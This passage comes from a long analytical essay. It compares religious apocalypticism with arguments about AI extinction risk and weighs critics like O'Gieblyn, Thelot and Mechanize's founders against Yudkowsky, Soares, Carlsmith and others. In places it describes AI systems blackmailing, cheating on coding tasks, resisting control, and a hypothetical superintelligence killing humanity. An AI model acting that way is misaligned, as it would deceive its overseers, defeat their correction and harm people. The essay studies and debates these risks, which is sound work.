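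People who read the doom headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less worried about present harms. In the first study they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too, by 0.18 points, though the third study gave only weak support for this. One result from the second study fits O'Gieblyn's view. The doom headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this just missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), and the third study did not reproduce it. Even after reading about extinction, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

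This is good evidence against the idea that talk of extinction uses up a person's fixed stock of worry. It is weaker evidence against O'Gieblyn's claim, which was about public conversation. Five headlines in one sitting can't show the effects of years of coverage, and the participants weren't assigning reporters, awarding grants or drafting bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and leaves the effect on institutions open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers political leaders and still finds the charge of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. That attention might have grown faster without such talk, but this claim needs evidence.

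By March 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, people had collectively stopped talking about the end of the world. If talk of doom had been crowding out practical discussion, one would expect that discussion to have followed. Instead, the centre described people starting to use AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties. This is an impression from a podcast, not a measurement, but it suggests that doom is not the only thing that draws attention away from present harms.

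### The elect, the far future and inevitability

O'Gieblyn sees the doctrine of the elect in Altman's rhetoric. As she remembers one of his tweets, people who get on board with the future will survive and the rest will fall behind, much as her family expected to survive the destruction of the world because they had honoured God. She gives neither the tweet's wording nor its date, so it is weak evidence. Konstantinou quotes Altman as also saying that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime, which someone certain of his own salvation would be unlikely to say.

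Thelot (2026) makes a better case for the same point in *The AI Apocalypse*, without relying on the tweet. Thelot argues that only people with money and access could upload their minds or leave the planet, and notes that existing AI systems already misidentify Black faces and screen out disabled job applicants. This inequality is a serious worry, but it isn't quite the same as election, because a government could in principle pay for everyone's upload, whereas nobody can add to the people God has chosen.

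Longtermism also reminds O'Gieblyn of premillennialism. The Christians she grew up with didn't care about climate change because they believed God was going to destroy the world anyway. Longtermists, she says, devote their energy to digital descendants they will never meet, a sort of afterlife that is supposed to make them good people. She calls this a way "to escape historical responsibility".

Premillennialists and longtermists may neglect the climate in similar ways, but their reasons are nearly opposite. A premillennialist can ignore it because she believes nothing people do will change how the world ends. A longtermist who ranks it low thinks that present choices could shape the next million years and that other dangers are more likely to end humanity for good. If anything, she has taken on too much responsibility. O'Gieblyn could make the stronger complaint that duties to people who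 don't exist yet are comfortable, because those people can't object to how anyone carries them out.

Her labels also shift within the conversation. Kurzweil's transhumanism was her example of postmillennial optimism, and she says longtermism is transhumanism renamed, yet she finds longtermism premillennial. Altman sounds to her like one of the premillennial elect, even though he is building the technology and promises great things from it.

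Her argument about inevitability is the strongest in the interview, partly because it doesn't depend on comparing ideas about AI to Christian prophecy. The people building AI talk as if it were the next stage of evolution, and many who dislike it accept it for the same reason. O'Gieblyn answers that anyone who doesn't believe in God, or in a purpose to history, has to admit that people are choosing to build these systems.

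*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) offers some support from the history of forecasting. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied instead on surveys of experts, concluding that machines would probably reach human-level intelligence by mid-century. The paper suggests that belief in the singularity was so common among those experts that it shaped their answers. This is an inference about the respondents' thinking, but it shows how a prophecy could reappear as what looks like survey data.

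A company could reply that AI is coming because of competition rather than destiny, since its rivals will carry on if it stops. O'Gieblyn doesn't consider this reply. Humanity may still have a choice that no single firm has, but making it would take collective action, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, and on this point they are her allies. In Nautilus' *Consciousness, Creativity, and Godlike AI*, she says that Altman and Elon Musk are "essentially trying to create a god", when narrowly trained systems could help with cancer or climate change. She also calls the prospect scary, because nobody can tell what such a thing will be like until it is in the world.

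O'Gieblyn returned to inevitability in *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* (The Yale Review, June 2026). In a 1985 essay, the feminist theorist Donna Haraway had made the cyborg, part human and part machine, a figure of political freedom. O'Gieblyn writes drily that we should now be on the brink of the "long-awaited dispensation of the cyborg", borrowing "dispensation" from her Bible teachers. She agrees with the sociologist Ruha Benjamin that critics must question the stories that make certain inventions feel inevitable, and she prefers Haraway's essay to corporate promises because it leaves the future open. Haraway also placed the cyborg "outside salvation history", a phrase that would support O'Gieblyn's argument but that she doesn't quote.

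The New York Review of Books introduces her other essay that month, "We Did Our Best!", in *Against AI* (2026). The essay begins with researchers who speak of their machines as children they are raising. Moravec had used the same image in the title of *Mind Children*, where the offspring inherit the future.

### What other writers infer from the likeness

In the same month as O'Gieblyn's interview, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (The rationalists are the online community around Yudkowsky's writing, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good.) Gebru and Torres ask what motivates the drive to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do whatever people can,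 according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* from Gebru's institute, DAIR. They trace the drive to Anglo-American eugenics. Like O'Gieblyn, they make an argument about historical origins, though they identify a different origin. Both accounts include Julian Huxley. O'Gieblyn traces the ideas through him to his friend Teilhard, while Gebru and Torres stress that he was a eugenicist. They conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety.

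In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. The question is fair, because the label covers both Yudkowsky and people at the companies whose work he wants to ban, and their shared intellectual origins can't explain why they disagree.

In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*, Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, draws on her fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists and groups preoccupied with superintelligence. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a "millenarian project" because its ultimate goal always seems to lie in the future. But the same is true of any long engineering project until it succeeds. They think AI will "probably" neither save nor destroy us, which doesn't follow from the comparison with millenarianism. Singler's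 remarks to Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* are more careful, and could be right whatever AI turns out to do. She says that people who dismiss religion while borrowing its language miss a chance to examine themselves and to learn from religious thinkers, who have asked the same questions for millennia.

Thelot infers much more. He identifies six stages in most end-times stories: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention from above and a utopia. In the AI version, the researcher who solves alignment is the saviour. Thelot concludes that the warnings are therefore "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as expressions of ancient anxieties. This resembles the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by its origin, although Thelot has mostly shown what the belief looks like, not where it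 came from. His own example of a secular rescue, in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second, weakens this conclusion. A warning about a real asteroid would fit much of the pattern, and policymakers would be foolish to ignore it for that reason.

Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, looks instead for Yudkowsky's motive. He compares Yudkowsky and Soares's book with the thought of the mystic Simone Weil, who believed people should accept death as the last step in emptying themselves before God. He also draws on the critic Frank Kermode, who argued that stories of the end give shape to lives spent in the middle of history. Watkins notes that Yudkowsky's brother died in 2004, aged 19, and quotes the eulogy, in which Yudkowsky wrote that no sentient being deserves death. He concludes that Yudkowsky was always really writing "about and against death", not about AI.

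Grief may well explain why Yudkowsky cares so much, but it explains his early enthusiasm for superintelligence, which he hoped would abolish death, better than it explains his present campaign to ban it. Someone driven mainly by the fear of dying would have a strong reason to keep building the one machine he thought could save him. Watkins admits that he can't say whether AI will kill everyone, so his reading is not evidence against the book's prediction.

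## How AI-safety writers answer the charge of religion, 2007 to 2026

AI-safety writers often rely on the distinction between why someone fears AI and whether that person is right about it. Yudkowsky may be right about AI even if Watkins is right about why he fears it. None of these writers replies to O'Gieblyn by name. They were answering a newspaper reporter, hostile critics or one another, and usually the charge was cruder than hers, that AI doom is a religion and so nobody need take it seriously.

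### Whether it matters where a belief came from

The quickest answer is that the charge commits the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists believe in the ring because of their experiments, and the daydream gives them no reason to doubt it.

Zack M. Davis, a programmer who has followed Yudkowsky's circle since the 2000s, answered at more length in an August 2025 email to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter who was writing a book about the rationalists. Metz had stressed the analogy between religion and belief in the singularity. Davis replied that people who worry about AI group it with global warming and asteroid strikes, and that beliefs should be judged by probability, not by the literary genre they seem to fit. About seven in ten of the things a forecaster calls 70 per cent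 likely should happen, and anyone can keep track of which forecasters do better. Davis added that people who doubt human-level AI is near are also making an uncertain, probabilistic argument, so they can't dismiss the other side for having only an argument.

Davis is right about the logic, but comparing AI risk to asteroids and global warming makes it look better supported than it is. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and climate scientists can check decades of forecasts against the temperatures that followed, but nobody has a similar record for predictions of human extinction.

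At 17, Davis wrote in his diary that dreams of a "technotopia" were a lot like religious stories of salvation, only more plausible. He now considers this the layman's default reaction and thinks it is wrong, because the correct concepts for a new phenomenon would not particularly resemble humanity's old fears and fantasies. But if so, a close resemblance is some evidence that a concept is incorrect. By Davis's own standard, O'Gieblyn's parallels should count against uploading, where they are closest.

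A critic can also accept that a belief's origins don't settle whether it is true and still think they matter. People have repeatedly expected the end of the world, on very different grounds, so they probably have a tendency to believe in it that doesn't depend on the evidence. That is a reason to check such beliefs harder than others. Yudkowsky accepted much of this principle in "The Genetic Fallacy" (2008), where he wrote that someone who learns that a source is untrustworthy should be very suspicious if all the ideas she took from it still seem right. The rule applies to comforting beliefs as well, since people also have a long habit of assuming that things will turn out fine. Pointing out the genetic fallacy therefore answers the claim that AI doom must be false because it looks religious, but not the demand for better evidence.

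### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Another answer is that the case for AI doom rests on premises about machines, which people can examine one at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies train AI systems instead of designing them, so they don't choose what a system ends up wanting. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and one result was a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Training will likewise give AI systems preferences that almost certainly differ from ours.
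2. Companies are trying to build systems that act on their own and are more capable than people, and if they carry on they will succeed.
3. Such a system would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own goals, and we would be unable to stop it.
4. Engineers can't reach safety by trial and error, because they can only test their methods on systems too weak to win. The methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough.

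The second premise has become easier to believe. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that AI systems already carry out tasks in addition to answering questions. The reviewer asked one to modify a computer game, and it did so flawlessly on the first try.

The sharpest attack on the whole argument comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and so has an obvious interest in the matter. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call Yudkowsky and Soares's book "more theology than science". They object to its method, not to its sounding religious. They say Yudkowsky and Soares build long chains of abstract reasoning about an all-powerful being that doesn't exist, illustrate them with parables, and offer nothing that anyone could test. Pointing out the genetic fallacy doesn't answer this objection, because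 the objection isn't about where the ideas came from.

But Barnett and colleagues then offer evidence against the theory they call untestable. Language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI found problems and patched them. Training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, while evolution could shape our motives only through the genome, so training should give engineers much finer control over the result. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of alarming behaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are recognisably human. These are good objections to the first and fourth premises, and nobody could make objections of this kind to the Book of Revelation.

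Yudkowsky and Soares do invite the charge of religion in one respect, by saying that a chatbot's friendly behaviour is weak evidence about its motives because its makers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. The comparison is a bit unfair, since we know a great deal about what coworkers want, and bad behaviour that survives training is probably stronger evidence than good behaviour that training produced. Still, if Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail heavily in favour of their theory and millions of harmless conversations as almost nothing against it, they should explain what good behaviour would change their minds.

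One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, replied that some of the dangerous behaviours might not show up until systems are very capable. That could be true, but someone could also say it to protect a theory from every observation made before the end, so it is even more important to test the premises about present systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge that they sound like prophets of doom mainly by defending plain speech. Before their book came out, Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist, and that somebody has to say what is happening. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares argues that campaigners who talk about deepfakes or job losses when they really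 fear extinction are being dishonest, and that listeners notice. He adds that he and Yudkowsky "dearly hope" the heads of AI companies are wrong to expect systems that outperform human researchers within one to four years.

That hope distinguishes them from believers who long for the end. But it doesn't answer the comparison, because many failed prophets were sincere, and some were reluctant, such as Jonah, who fled by ship to avoid prophesying.

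### The record of failed doomsdays

Thelot compares AI doom to a list of dates on which the world was supposed to end. In *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, Pessimists Archive compares it to one secular prediction, the biologist Paul Ehrlich's warning in *The Population Bomb* (1968) of famines that never came. World population has more than doubled since then.

Ben Landau-Taylor gives the fullest history of apocalyptic scares in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). In the 1930s British politicians expected bombing to wipe out civilisation. Later generations expected the same of nuclear explosions, then of radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. He thinks each scare follows much the same course. Intellectuals describe something that would be fatal if taken to its extreme, popularisers announce that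 it is coming soon, and after twenty or thirty years the public loses interest.

Landau-Taylor also offers a rival history to O'Gieblyn's. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the 1860s, when trains and factories were already transforming daily life and most people in the West were Christians. He finds it everywhere after 1918, and attributes it to the shock of industrial war. If Christian expectation were enough to produce the fear, it should have appeared earlier. Christianity did supply some of the language, though. In 1932, a mining writer he quotes warned readers about the Gadarene swine and the fate of Nineveh.

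A run of failed warnings should lower one's starting estimate that the next is right. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success after *n* failures in a row at 1/(*n* + 2). That is 10 per cent after eight failed warnings and about 0.5 per cent after two hundred, so the estimate depends heavily on which warnings one counts. The failure of dates worked out from scripture is evidence that scripture is a poor guide to dates, but only weak evidence against arguments from computer science.

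Even the secular predictions on Landau-Taylor's list are not all clear failures. Nuclear winter is untested because there has been no nuclear war, although he cites smoke from oil fires and wildfires as evidence against the models. People prevented some of the other disasters. By his own account, rich countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A warning that leads people to fix a problem shouldn't be a reason to doubt later warnings.

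*Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post for people who meet this objection in argument, calls it valid but weak. According to the post, the objection is a reasonable heuristic for anyone who hasn't yet looked at the evidence, but a poor excuse for not looking. Landau-Taylor would agree that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits. The post also appeals to worried experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which helps less because distinguished scientists also backed several of the earlier scares.

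*Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes a stranger reply, drawing on what Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call the "anthropic shadow". If humanity had faced ten dangers, each with an even chance of killing everyone, its chance of surviving them all would have been about one in a thousand. But any survivors would look back on ten failed warnings, just as they would if the dangers had been imaginary. Nobody can ever observe a correct prediction of extinction, so survivors would find that every such prediction had failed, whether the risks had been large or small.

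Writers disagree about whether this makes the record worthless. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024) that there is no such bias. A prisoner who survives a volley from fifty marksmen couldn't have observed his own death, yet he can reasonably conclude that they meant to miss. Similarly, humanity's survival may be some evidence that the dangers were small.

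The argument applies only to predictions of extinction. Most failed prophets also predicted things that survivors would have seen, such as Christ's return, famines in the 1970s or drowned cities by 2015, and the argument gives no reason to discount those failures.

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to kill everyone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* takes the danger from AI very seriously but warns readers not to infer too much from the fact that Yudkowsky in particular thinks we are doomed. Pessimists Archive wants him to name a date by which he will admit he was wrong if nothing has happened. He deliberately gives no dates. This is consistent with his claim, which is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, whenever that may be, but it also means that the passing of time without a catastrophe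 cannot prove him wrong.

### Cults, substitutes for religion and "deep atheism"

Yudkowsky worried about the religious comparison long before O'Gieblyn published on it. In "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" (2007), he argued that any group with a cause drifts towards cultishness, much as hot and cold objects drift towards the same temperature, and that devotion to reason doesn't protect a group unless its members keep working against the drift. He thus conceded that his own movement was susceptible, but the argument doesn't address whether the movement's forecasts are true.

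In "Is Humanism a Religion-Substitute?" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed testing secular songs, rituals and ways of thinking by asking whether they would still make sense if human beings had never had religion. He also pointed out that people dreamed of flying by magic potion long before the Wright brothers, and that only the potion was irrational. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks an old wish discredits a new machine, but the Wright brothers had a working aeroplane to support their case. His test is harder to apply than he suggests, because O'Gieblyn claims that without Christianity nobody would have come to expect a final transformation of history, and no one can rerun history to check.

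Michael Vassar, who once ran the institute that became MIRI, gave a less flattering explanation of Yudkowsky's success. In an October 2025 conversation with Metz that Davis recorded, Vassar said that Kurzweil's predictions had come true to an astonishing degree, yet Yudkowsky had become the bigger name without a similar record. He said this was because the market for apocalyptic warnings grows faster than the credit people earn by predicting correctly. Davis had told Metz that Yudkowsky won followers because his philosophy made sense to technical people. Both explanations could be true, but Vassar's is very close to Landau-Taylor's and comes from an insider.

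In "Deep atheism and AI risk" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concedes that the worry about AI, in the form it takes among Yudkowsky's followers, has something like a spiritual attitude behind it. He distinguishes ordinary or "shallow" atheists, who stop believing in a good and all-powerful God, from "deep" atheists, who also come to distrust everything else that might have taken God's place: nature, tradition, parents and finally intelligence itself. Yudkowsky's parents were Orthodox Jews, and by his own account, losing his trust in them along with their God was formative.

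This distrust of intelligence leads to the concern about AI. Many people hope that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is good and then do it. Carlsmith sees a remnant of theism in that hope, because it assumes that goodness reaches into the world through reason. For Yudkowsky, intelligence helps an agent get what it wants but can't determine what it wants. If we value one particular arrangement of things among countless others, a mind that nobody has given our values will probably aim at something else. Carlsmith compares this to shaking a box of sand, which you shouldn't expect to produce a sandcastle.

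This nearly reverses O'Gieblyn's reading. She hears the premillennialism of her childhood in talk of AI doom, but premillennialists trust that God is in charge of the catastrophe and will rescue believers. Yudkowsky, by contrast, once wrote that "no rescuer hath the rescuer". On Carlsmith's account, he is like someone who has left a religion and is determined never to repeat its mistake. Religion still matters to the history of the idea because Yudkowsky was reacting against it.

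Carlsmith doesn't think the attitude proves anything. How far to trust a parent, an institution or a machine is mostly an empirical question, and he notes that evidence can quickly overturn a starting assumption. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, for example, but he can still point to his car. The same applies to AI, since engineers don't produce its goals at random. He also finds a case where the pessimism goes beyond the evidence. Yudkowsky illustrates nature's cruelty with an experiment in which beetles, bred for small populations, took to eating larvae, especially female ones, but Carlsmith couldn't find that result in the paper Yudkowsky cites. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, explores a more hopeful attitude that he calls "optimistic cosmism", though a hopeful temperament is no better as evidence than a gloomy one.

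### Which premises the evidence supports

Yudkowsky and Soares's second premise doesn't depend on when very capable systems arrive, though much of the public argument is about dates. Landau-Taylor thinks forecasts of their arrival are just a shared feeling presented in graphs. His best example is a long 2020 analysis by Ajeya Cotra of when "transformative AI" would arrive. To simplify the analysis, she assumed a path that she admitted was "relatively unrealistic". He also denies that researchers' predictions, such as those Katja Grace has collected, are any evidence of the real date.

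Landau-Taylor may be right about the dates. But the premise is only that companies will succeed if they carry on, and a wrong forecast of the year doesn't settle whether they will. He himself accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time.

In November the independent evaluator METR published its "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026". It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. That is an early, partial form of the feedback in Good's intelligence explosion. Faster progress bears on the fourth premise because it would shorten the long middle period that Barnett and colleagues expect, in which AI systems are strong enough to cause trouble but weak enough to correct. However,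 a doubling of pace falls short of runaway progress, the estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The dispute over the fourth premise concerns the period between weak AI systems and unstoppable ones. Barnett and colleagues expect systems in that period to be able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft can today, and they think engineers will learn from the problems they see. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing AI to enslaved dragons, which would roast their masters once fully grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. The same ignorance counts against their own confidence, since nobody has yet corrected a system strong enough to win.

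None of this establishes that AI will cause human extinction. The third premise, that such a system would kill everyone and nobody could stop it, has the least evidence because no such system exists to examine. Even if very capable systems arrive soon and training keeps surprising the companies that do it, the systems might still have goals that people can live with.
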